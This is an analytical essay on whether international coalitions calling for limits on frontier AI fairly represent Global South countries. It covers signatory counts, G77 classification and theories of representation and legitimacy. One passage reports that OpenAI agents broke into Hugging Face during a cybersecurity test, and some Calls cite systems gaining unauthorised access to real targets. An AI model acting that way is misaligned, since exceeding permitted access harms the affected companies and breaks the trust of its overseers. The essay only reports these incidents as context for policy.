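# The Global South in international coalitions on AI risk: representation, legitimacy and support for prohibitions

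## Calls for global AI limits and the countries outside the major powers

Since 2023, scientists, campaign groups and governments have published appeals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon, bring down the computer networks that banks and hospitals run on, or escape human control. Most of the organisers work in North America or Europe, and nearly all the companies that build the most powerful systems are American or Chinese, although most of the world's people live elsewhere. Critics object that Western and Chinese elites lead these appeals, while governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific care more about access to the technology, economic development and the harms that AI already causes.

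An AI risk coalition is a group of people, organisations or governments from several countries who jointly call for limits on dangerous AI. A Call is the public text in which they do this, and others can sign it.

### Which countries make up the Global South

"Global South" means the developing countries of the five regions just named. The grouping has little to do with latitude, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. These countries have lower average incomes, in most cases a history of colonial rule, and tend to negotiate together. At the United Nations, developing countries negotiate as the G77, which 77 states founded in 1964 and which now has more than 130 members. G77 membership is the best available measure for counting Global South countries because the list is public and states choose to be on it.

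Some writers prefer "Global Majority", because most people live in these countries and because "South" defines them by their distance from a rich North. But "Global Majority" often refers to people rather than states, a usage that includes people of African, Asian or Latin American descent who live in London or San Francisco. A Nigerian-born researcher at a Californian laboratory belongs to the Global Majority in this sense, but her signature on a call for AI limits isn't evidence of Nigeria's position.

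Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Türkiye show how unsettled the boundary of the Global South is. Singapore belongs to the G77 but is richer per head than most of Europe. The UAE is also a rich G77 member, and it builds its own AI models. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) describes an Emirati minister presenting the Falcon family of models, which includes one for the Emirati dialect. Türkiye is outside the G77 and belongs to NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, yet the UN's trade and development agency classes it as a developing economy.

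China is the hardest country to classify. It supports the G77 but does not consider itself a member, which is why UN documents refer to "the Group of 77 and China". According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), it has nominated a centre for a UN network that builds AI expertise in developing countries. It is also one of the two countries whose AI laboratories worry other countries. On the question of who gets a say over AI limits, China belongs with the major powers, however it describes itself in other negotiations.

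Measures of Global South representation depend on which countries the term includes. Of the 22 leaders who first signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint Norwegian and Finnish initiative, five represent G77 states. Excluding the high-income members (Bahrain, Singapore and the UAE) leaves two, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa.

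### What the Calls would limit, and who signs them

A red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI use, behaviour or capability that the parties consider unacceptable. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes the best-known proposal as covering both what AI systems may do and what humans may do with them. Countries that agree on one kind of limit may well disagree on the other.

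Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When more capable models appear, an older one can lose that status without becoming any safer, while becoming cheaper and easier to copy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, makes a related point in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He argues that risks from the frontier models of a few American and Chinese labs are important, but that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

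Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Csaba Kőrösi, a Hungarian diplomat and former president of the UN General Assembly, expects humanity to meet an intelligence higher than its own "within a few years". Many specialists doubt such forecasts. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) notes that AI researchers disagree about the risks and the pace even in Norway, which helped to launch a Call.

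Coalitions differ in what their signatories can contribute. Prominent individuals speak for themselves and bring knowledge or fame. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes one such gathering, whose more than 200 participants included laureates, employees of AI companies, nuclear weapons researchers and religious leaders. Organisations bring staff and money, and some are accountable to members. Only governments can turn a call into law, and a president signs with the authority of an office. A single text may combine these types of signatory, such as professors and campaign groups, or prime ministers and the heads of the companies they propose to regulate.

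### From open letters to government texts

The main texts, in order of date:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, gathered scientists and company executives behind a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
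- November 2023: 28 countries, by the count in eNCA's *UN chief leads calls for 'united' response to AI threats*, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on managing the risks of frontier AI together.
- September 2025: two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, joined a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), which asks governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026.
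- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
- July 2026: the adopters of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) asked governments and developers for restraint in the most destabilising uses of AI and for ways of sharing its benefits.
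- 21 September 2026: Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and a study of a possible international institution.
- 9 November 2026: governments and AI companies that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had brought together signed the Paris Call for AI security, which, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), commits them to common evaluations, early warning of serious incidents and ways to shut systems down.
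- 23 November 2026: the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, closed a summit in Bridgetown by asking UN members to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risk, which Guterres wants within a year, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports.

Three of the nine date from the last ten weeks of this period, and all three came from heads of government or the UN. A run of security incidents in the summer of 2026 explains much of the timing. In July, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. American state legislators called the summer's events a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier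 AI Safety Laws* (2026). The Norwegian-Finnish text refers to systems that gained unauthorised access to real-world targets, and Gill says the hacking incidents were the reason for the Bridgetown summit.

Apart from the incidents, the alarm reached governments partly through the companies that build the systems. Støre told a Norwegian newspaper that he was responding to concerns raised by people in the AI companies, according to Anews. Gill also reports that 135 countries mentioned AI in speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The count is good evidence of attention but weak evidence of support for limits, since it also includes leaders who mention AI to ask for cheaper computing power.

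The demands grew softer as the signatories changed from academics to national leaders. Campaigners had asked for a pause, then for enforceable prohibitions, then for an outright ban on superintelligence. The Norwegian-Finnish text contains no prohibitions, and the Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it creates no agency and sets no threshold for intervention, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories. The Paris commitments concern testing, reporting and responsibility. The hosts in Bridgetown asked for talks to start, barely five weeks before the Global Call's deadline for a finished agreement.

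The text with the broadest backing was also the least demanding. It came from the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in the Bletchley series to take place in a developing country. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed the statement, which contains only voluntary initiatives. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* lists wider access to AI resources among the statement's main themes. The United States signed, though the head of its delegation had just said "we totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the broad support as a sign that the statement suited AI companies. That may be unfair to the governments that signed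 for the access provisions, but a long list of signatory states is, by itself, poor evidence of a strong limit.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

In 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that give countries without an AI industry a regular place in the discussion, though neither can bind a state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines. Like the UN's climate panel, it assesses the science and leaves policy to governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Guterres said in his opening speech that the Panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue supplies direction.

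The Panel's early output gives some support to both camps in the argument over priorities. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". It released a brief on loss of human control on the day of the Norwegian-Finnish launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Another of its papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member at the University of Pretoria, says that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports. The people who weigh the evidence overlap to some extent with those who campaign on it, since the Panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua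 Bengio, also signed the Global Call and took part in the Paris meeting.

Guterres says that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The figure can't be exactly right if "discussion" is read broadly, because the UN has 193 members and 86 countries had signed the New Delhi statement five months earlier, which leaves about 107. But it is plausible as a rough figure, and it means that more than half of the world's governments had taken no part in the earlier rounds.

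### Consent against urgency

People who insist on global consent point first to those who have to live under the rules. Mottley says small states often get no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to UN India (2026). A text can also affect many countries that did not sign it. Macron has argued that acceptance of the Paris principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If large economies adopted that condition, 18 heads of state and government would have set trading conditions for an industry that serves everybody.

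According to a policy memo from Uppsala University (2026), states without frontier AI must either adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, or hold back and risk falling behind permanently. Limits that other countries negotiate would set the terms of that choice. Leaving these states out also weakens enforcement, because a prohibition works only if every state that could host a forbidden project enforces it, and a government that had no part in making a rule has little reason to spend money policing it. Inviting countries to sign a finished text doesn't give them a say in what it contains. The Norwegian-Finnish Call grew from 20 states to 32 in two months, by the count in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, but the newcomers were endorsing a text that others had already written.

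The argument for agreeing limits before every country is represented is that some harms from AI may be irreversible. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", and one of its signatories, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". If that is right, an inclusive process that finishes too late would protect nobody. Poor countries would be the most exposed, since Gill cites a World Bank count of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. No laboratory asked Barbados before training a model that could break into a Barbadian bank, so waiting also leaves in place a decision that a few companies made without anyone's consent.

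Advocates of moving quickly can also argue that the first limits would bind very few actors, most of them in two countries, and that requiring universal agreement gives those two countries a veto. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention) are a discouraging precedent. Governments recently extended them to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung.

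Whether a global AI limit should wait for real consultation with countries outside the major powers depends largely on how long that would take and how close the danger is, and nobody knows either well. It also depends on whom the limit would bind, which can change after the agreement is signed. A cap on the largest models restrains a handful of rich companies today, but in ten years it might restrain a laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta that had no part in negotiating it.

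## What would make a coalition representative and legitimate

Critics who say that the Calls leave out the Global South may mean that too few people from those countries signed, that nobody there chose the people who did, or that the texts neglect what those countries need. Adding twenty signatories from Africa would address only the first complaint.

### Representation as a role and as a claim

Much of the modern discussion starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, she distinguished four senses of the word. Formalistic representation consists of authorisation, the process that gives someone the right to act for others (such as an election), and accountability, the power of those others to punish or remove her afterwards. Descriptive representation means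 that the representative shares the origin or circumstances of the people she stands for. Substantive representation means acting in their interests, whoever does it. Symbolic representation is the way a monarch or a flag stands for a country.

Someone can represent people in one of these senses but not another. A Norwegian minister who secures free use of a model-testing centre for Malawi has represented Malawians substantively, though they didn't choose him and can't dismiss him. A Malawian professor whom organisers invite for her nationality represents Malawians descriptively, even if she asks for nothing that Malawi needs.

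In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argues that representation is a "precarious and curious sort of claim about a dynamic relationship", rather than a fact that elections produce. Someone claims to stand for a group, or says that someone else does, and the audience can accept or reject the claim. An organiser who tells reporters that a Call has backing "from seventy countries" is making such a claim about people, most of whom have never heard of the Call.

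It matters a great deal who judges a claim to represent others. Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, points out that this audience could be the group in question, the whole constituency or the politicians who make the decision. A minister in Brussels may accept a London campaigner as the voice of African civil society because it saves him a round of consultation. Saward, in *Making Representations*, ties democratic legitimacy to acceptance by an appropriate constituency under certain conditions. For an AI Call, that constituency would presumably be the people the organisers claim to speak for, and silence from people who never heard the claim can't count as acceptance. Better evidence would be a parliamentary vote, a resolution by a trade union federation, or at least a public dispute in the country's own newspapers.

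### Legitimacy for a campaign and for a treaty

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish normative legitimacy, which means having the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which means being widely believed to have that right. An institution can have one without the other, but it will struggle to get anything done if nobody believes it has the right to rule.

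Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about European integration, distinguished input legitimacy, a right to be heeded that comes from who takes part in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from the decision's results. People who want AI limits urgently tend to rely on results, and their critics on participation. But it's hard to know whether results are good without asking the people who live with them. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes how the Gates Foundation gave some $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics argue that the foundation's higher pay drew health workers away from primary care. People in Botswana had little influence over the programme.

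For Buchanan and Keohane, to rule is to issue rules and attach penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. A legitimate ruler gives people a reason to comply whatever they think of a particular rule, as a club member has a reason to follow the club's rules because he agreed to them. An open letter cannot give people such a reason. The arguments for keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, for example, are equally good with or without a Brazilian signature. A campaign that can only persuade therefore needs neither authorisation nor the consent of states, but it does need to be honest about whom it speaks for, especially when the organisers offer the breadth of their list of signatories as a reason to listen.

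A treaty is different because a government must apply even the clauses it argued against. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make such an arrangement legitimate. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. Even a weak state that is democratic may consent only because staying out would do it too much harm, as with the World Trade Organization (WTO). A global vote isn't possible either, because there is no worldwide political community or structure to hold one.

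Their own standard keeps the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies as a presumptive requirement and adds three criteria. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed. And its conduct should match its professed goals. A WTO that promised all its members gains from trade but consistently shut out the weaker ones would undermine its legitimacy, as would an AI treaty that promised shared benefits but delivered only restrictions.

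Accountability requires a standard, information about performance and someone able to impose a penalty. According to Buchanan and Keohane, most global institutions are accountable in some way, but often to the wrong people, as the World Bank has traditionally been to its biggest donors. They want outsiders to be able to contest who holds an institution to account and by what standard. They would also presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld the information that outsiders need to judge it. An AI body would find this requirement hard to meet because it would have good reasons to keep some results secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone else design one. But if Ghana's government couldn't see the results, it would have to rely on what the countries that host the laboratories told it.

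Several of the 2026 AI texts fall between a letter and a treaty. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that what legitimacy requires depends partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority. If Macron's market-access condition took effect, those communities would include software exporters in countries that never signed the Paris principles.

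### The all-affected argument

The moral argument for including everyone in decisions about frontier AI is short:

1. Those whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Decisions about frontier AI affect everyone.
3. So everyone should have a say in them.

The all-affected principle holds that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code. They credit its modern form to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Dahl also saw that it might extend across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

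Who has a right to take part under the all-affected principle depends on what "affected" means. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) illustrates the problem with counting only actual effects. Suppose one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If the first option wins, only A had a right to take part, although B also had something at stake. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must cover everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Almost any decision could affect almost anybody, because any dollar or hour spent on one purpose might have gone to another. Goodin accepted that the principle would therefore, at least as an ideal, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

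The claim that frontier AI affects everyone is easiest to defend if possible effects count, because a farmer in Chad who has never used a chatbot could still die in an engineered pandemic. But by that standard the farmer also has a claim to vote on Oslo's bus routes, so his claim to be heard on AI is not special.

*INGOs, All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024) reads the all-affected principle more narrowly, counting people as affected only when a decision significantly affects their basic interests. This excludes bus routes in Oslo but includes frontier AI if the risks are anything like what the Calls' organisers believe, so a campaigner who warns of human extinction can hardly deny that the farmer has a stake. Someone who doubts those risks may still have to include him, because a limit on AI could also deprive him of something, perhaps a diagnosis that no doctor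 within a day's journey could make. It is therefore hard to deny that AI affects everyone if one expects it to be either very dangerous or very useful.

How large a say each person should have is less clear. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, would weight votes by how much a decision affects each voter. This partly answers the objection about "everybody on everything", since the farmer's vote on bus routes would count for almost nothing. Nobody could calculate such weights for AI while experts disagree about the stakes. But people can have a say without voting. Fung and Gray also count standing to speak at a city council or the UN, and rules that require decision-makers to review the effects on other people.

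Lagerspetz makes the more damaging objection that if a vote of all humanity is impossible, the principle gives no guidance on which smaller group should decide instead. A vote of 193 governments might be closer to the ideal than a deal between two, or it might let dictators speak for people they have imprisoned. Anna Stilz, as summarised by Fung and Gray, adds that a minority can have a vote and still lack the numbers to protect itself. Small countries might therefore gain more from guaranteed rights under an AI treaty than from a vote on its contents.

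The all-subjected principle also applies to treaties. It holds that people have a right to help make the laws they must obey. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. A state that must inspect its own data centres under a treaty can make this kind of claim, but the principle does not apply to an open letter, which binds nobody. The principle also has problems, and *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) recommends treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

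Urgency changes what people can reasonably demand under the all-affected argument. Those with most to lose from a late agreement would probably prefer that someone act first. They could still insist that the limit expire unless a wider group that includes them renews it. Buchanan and Keohane insist that institutions be able to revise their own terms, which supports such an arrangement. The risk is that the governments that declare an emergency also decide when it ends.

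### Inclusion as a duty and as a strategy

Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, published Adan's blog post *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which gives moral and practical reasons for inclusion. The moral reason is close to the all-affected argument. Adan argues that systems built in a few countries can spread misinformation, bias or unemployment anywhere, so it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions about them.

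Most of her reasons are instrumental, though. Enforcement gets harder as AI capabilities spread, because a single country that failed to stop people publishing software useful for making biological weapons could undo everyone else's work. Governments that join early are more likely to stay committed, and can object to features that would put others off later. If Western countries leave out the Global South, China may organise those countries instead. Global South countries also have expertise that richer countries lack, for instance from collecting and labelling the data that AI companies use.

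These reasons support including fewer countries than the moral one does. They favour India, Brazil and the UAE, which have engineers, data centres or influence over their neighbours, but give much less reason to include Tuvalu. They would also weaken if a few states could enforce a limit alone, perhaps by controlling the supply of advanced chips. The moral reason applies equally to Tuvalu and India, and doesn't depend on who controls the chips.

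Adan writes that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) "seemingly faltered" because excluding countries bred mistrust among them. She gives no evidence for this, and the way each agreement failed suggests other causes. The MAI, which OECD members began negotiating in 1995, was meant to protect foreign investors. It collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, when the members were already divided over exceptions for culture and over labour and environmental standards. ACTA, which dealt with counterfeit goods and copyright infringement, had two developing countries, Mexico and Morocco, among its negotiators. It failed in 2012, when the European Parliament voted it down after street protests in European cities.

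In both cases the decisive refusal came from within rich countries. Mistrust elsewhere may have added to the difficulties and might well have stopped either agreement from spreading, but both failed before that could be tested. The protests against ACTA suggest that closed negotiations can provoke opposition, since secrecy was one of the protesters' complaints, but the people who felt shut out were largely European citizens. Adan also mentions a success for the exclusive approach, an agreement on a global minimum tax rate that was first discussed in the OECD and G20 and that more than 130 countries eventually joined. The best practical argument for early inclusion is that AI capabilities are spreading, and this argument doesn't depend on why the two older agreements failed.

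### Judging organisers by their use of power

Unelected non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote several of the Calls. *The Economist* raised this complaint in 2000 when it asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, considers it irrelevant. In a survey she cites, fewer than one in ten of the NGOs examined claimed to speak for the South, so an NGO accused of representing people badly may reply that it never tried to represent them. NGOs also do research, lobby and shape public debate, which are not necessarily forms of representation. Where better local representatives exist, an international NGO may do more for democracy by making way for them than by trying to represent people as well as it can.

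One of her two cases is a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform. It required companies to show that their minerals either came from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. ENOUGH, an American NGO, and Global Witness, a British one, helped write the provision and, by her account, influenced who spoke at an official meeting about its rules. Academics and activists in both countries had warned that mining companies would leave, putting tens of thousands of Congolese out of work, and that the minerals trade did little to drive the conflict. Rubenstein thinks these predictions largely came true, although ENOUGH disputes this.

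Whether or not the two groups claimed to represent the miners, they had what Rubenstein calls quasi-governmental power: they could shape the policies of coercive institutions, directly or through public opinion. She would ask whether they misused it, and describes four ways in which NGOs do so:

- They significantly undermine the basic interests of poor and marginalised people.
- They displace those people, or representatives with a better claim to speak for them.
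- They acquire or keep the capacity to interfere in those people's lives without any pressure to take their views into account, which gives local groups a reason to flatter them.
- They make "lowball" offers, which a weaker partner accepts only because injustice has left it with nothing better.

Oxfam does better by this standard. In 2011 it and three Ghanaian NGOs published a report arguing that Ghana's public health insurance might cover as little as 18% of the population, well below the 62% implied by the insurance authority. The authority accused Oxfam of trying to "tarnish a home grown African initiative", but later changed its method and produced a much lower estimate. Ghana had a lively democracy in which officials and activists could contest the report, and Rubenstein argues that this limited Oxfam's power even though nobody had elected it. Oxfam may still have displaced the Ghanaian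 organisations to some extent, since the World Bank kept calling the joint work "the Oxfam report".

Montanaro, another political theorist, argues that self-appointed groups can and should count as representatives, and that some of them represent people democratically. Her approach suits organisers who claim to speak for humanity, and Rubenstein concedes that anyone who makes such a claim has accepted being judged by it. For organisers who make no such claim, looking at how much power they hold can reveal problems that counting signatories would miss. An open letter that governments ignore gives its organisers little power to misuse. An organiser who drafts language for ministers, or picks which African expert addresses the UN, has much more, and should ask who would otherwise have been heard.

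Rubenstein derived her principles from only two cases, and harm was hard to establish even though the miners and mines could be counted. Harm from an excessive limit on AI would probably be harder to establish, because it would consist largely of forgone benefits, and the limit's good effects would be disasters that never happened. In practice, displacement will often be easier to detect than damage to anyone's interests.

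### Three imaginary signatories

A coalition's organisers might list a Nobel laureate under Bangladesh because she grew up there, though she now holds a chair in New York. She no longer shares the circumstances of people in Bangladesh, and she wouldn't lose her job if a limit on AI slowed the country's software industry. No one there authorised her to speak for them or can remove her. Her signature is still worth having, since she may understand the science and may press Bangladeshi interests harder than the country's own ministers do. The organisers can make the listing accurate by putting both places beside her name. But if they stop looking for anyone in Dhaka because they already have her, they leave out someone with a better claim to speak for Bangladesh.

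An elected president might sign a declaration after a telephone call from another head of government, with no discussion in parliament and little press coverage. He has an authorisation that no laureate or NGO can match, and voters can remove him, but they can't hold him to account for a signature they never heard of. This defect is minor in a statement of intent, which his successor can drop, but it would be serious in a treaty. A debate and vote in parliament would largely repair it. If he had taken power in a coup, Buchanan and Keohane would say that his consent had no legitimacy to transfer, whatever its legal force.

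A researcher in Lagos whose salary comes from an American foundation is harder to judge. She lives in Nigeria and will live under whatever rules result, which gives her knowledge that the laureate may have lost, although her life may have little in common with that of a farmer in the north of the country. Only the foundation can punish her for what she signs, by declining to renew her grant. Her opinions may still be her own. The foundation may have chosen her because she already held them, and refusing foreign money might leave her without a research post. It would help to know whether she has ever contradicted the foundation in public and kept her grant, and whether she could change the text before she signed it.

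Rubenstein quotes Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader, who said that his side was "not very happy" with Global Witness or ENOUGH but was ready to work with them because they were very influential. Some signatories of AI Calls may have made the same calculation, but readers can't tell which ones from a list of names. A campaign could reasonably use the laureate, the president and the researcher together if it described each accurately. Only the president could commit a country to a treaty, though he may well have thought about AI less than the other two.

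## Where the signatories come from

CBS News describes Elon Musk as the most prominent signatory of the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. Musk comes from Pretoria but runs his companies from the United States, so whether he counts as South African or American depends on whether signatories are classified by birthplace or workplace. Classifying them by birthplace would add him to the Southern total, though few people would call him a voice of the Global South. Such choices determine how Southern a list looks, and organisers rarely explain them.

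### Choosing a counting rule

Counting signatories by region requires assigning each one to a country. Workplace is usually a better guide than citizenship or birthplace, because descriptive representation depends largely on shared circumstances, but some people work in more than one country. Maria Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, runs the news site Rappler in Manila, teaches at Columbia University in New York and holds both Philippine and American citizenship. It's best to decide in advance how to classify such people and to report the totals under each option. Organisations are usually classified by headquarters, so the Nairobi office of a Californian foundation counts as American even if all its staff are Kenyan.

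Sorting the countries by G77 membership gives odd results in some borderline cases. Chile belongs to the group although the World Bank classes it as high-income, while Mexico, which is poorer, left when it joined the OECD in 1994. The UN's regional groups, which states use to share out seats in UN elections, are a poor measure of the Global South because the Asia-Pacific group includes both Japan and Nepal. But counting by regional group can show that a whole region is missing, which a single G77 percentage cannot.

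The result also depends on whether one counts names, states or population. A count of names includes a country twice if its president and prime minister both sign. A count of states gives Iceland the same weight as Germany, while a count by population gives one signature from India more weight than dozens of others.

### The Norwegian-Finnish Call, worked in full

The launch list of 21 September 2026, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Five of the states are G77 members: Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, which signed through their president or prime minister, and Bahrain and the UAE, which signed through their foreign ministers.

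The income figures below follow the World Bank's classification of mid-2025, and the populations are rounded UN estimates.

| Rule | Launch list | UN membership or world |
|---|---|---|
| Names from G77 states | 5 of 22 (23%) | |
| States in the G77 | 5 of 20 (25%) | just over two thirds of UN members |
| States below the high-income level | 5 of 20 (25%) | about two thirds of UN members |
| African Group | 2 of 20 (10%) | 54 of 193 (28%) |
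| Latin American and Caribbean Group | none | 33 of 193 (17%) |
| Western European and Others Group | 11 of 20 (55%) | 28 of 193 (15%) |
| People living in G77 states | about 140 of 500 million (28%) | more than 60% of humanity |

If the list had mirrored the UN's membership, 13 or 14 of its 20 signatories would have been G77 states. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands signed at the launch, and no low-income country did either.

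Only Kenya and South Africa are in both of the groups behind the two 25% figures, so the matching figures don't confirm each other. Counting by G77 membership adds Bahrain, Singapore and the UAE, which are all rich. Counting by income adds Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, which are outside the G77. Counting every state that meets either criterion would make the Call look more Southern, with eight signatories out of 20, or 40%.

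Population is the least stable measure. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists India among the big AI powers that had not signed. If India alone had joined, the G77's share of signatory states would have risen from 25% to 29%, but its share of their combined population would have risen from 28% to more than 80%.

If von der Leyen's signature for the Commission counted as the support of all 27 EU members, the list would cover 39 states and the G77's share would fall to 13%. But that would make supporters of France, Italy and Poland, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* cites the absence of those three countries as a sign of European division. It is safer to leave the Commission out of any count of states.

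News reports differed on the number of signatory states from the launch onward. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the list. DCNews misreported the 22 leaders as 22 states. Stanciuc, working from the Dutch government's version a day later, gives 21 countries plus the Commission, so either another state had joined or the Commission was counted twice. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but its list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE.

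Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, and Head Topics counted 32 signatories in November. Neither report names the newcomers, so the G77's exact share can't be calculated from them. It has fallen to 16% (5 of 32) if none of the 12 newcomers belongs to the G77, or risen to as much as 53% (17 of 32) if all of them do. Even 53% would be below the G77's two-thirds share of UN members, assuming that no early signatory withdrew. The reports also don't show whether the Call still has no signatories from Latin America or South Asia.

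### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports more than 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations as signatories. Its website lists 65 of the individuals with their positions. One workable way to sort these 65 by country is to count each person under the country of their main current job, and former politicians under the country they served. Maria Ressa, for example, counts under the Philippines.

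Under that rule, seven of the 65, or 11%, belong to G77 countries. Three are Latin American: former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and former Argentine minister Gustavo Béliz. Three work in Africa. Gbenga Sesan runs the Nigerian digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative, Adetola Salau advises Nigeria's education minister, and Rachel Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Ressa is the seventh, and counting her under New York instead would leave six. Of the 65, 24 work in the United States, at least 23 in Europe and four in mainland China. None works in South Asia, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands or an Arab country.

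The organisers probably chose these 65 for their fame, so the other signatories may well come from a wider range of countries. Even so, for the G77's share of 300 signatories to match its two-thirds share of UN members, more than four fifths of the remaining 235 would have to work in G77 countries.

The organisations are more widely spread. The page has 101 entries, and because the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication appears twice, the true number is 100. At least 16 have their headquarters in a G77 country:

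- South Asia has six, including three in India, two in Nepal and the Bangladeshi network.
- Africa has five, among them Gambia Participates and several Nigerian groups.
- South-East Asia has three, in Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore.
- South America has two, the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet in Brazil and the Gabo Foundation in Colombia.

The figure could rise a little, because the names of some smaller signatories don't show where they are based. A Latin American total would also include C Minds, which is in Mexico, a country outside the G77.

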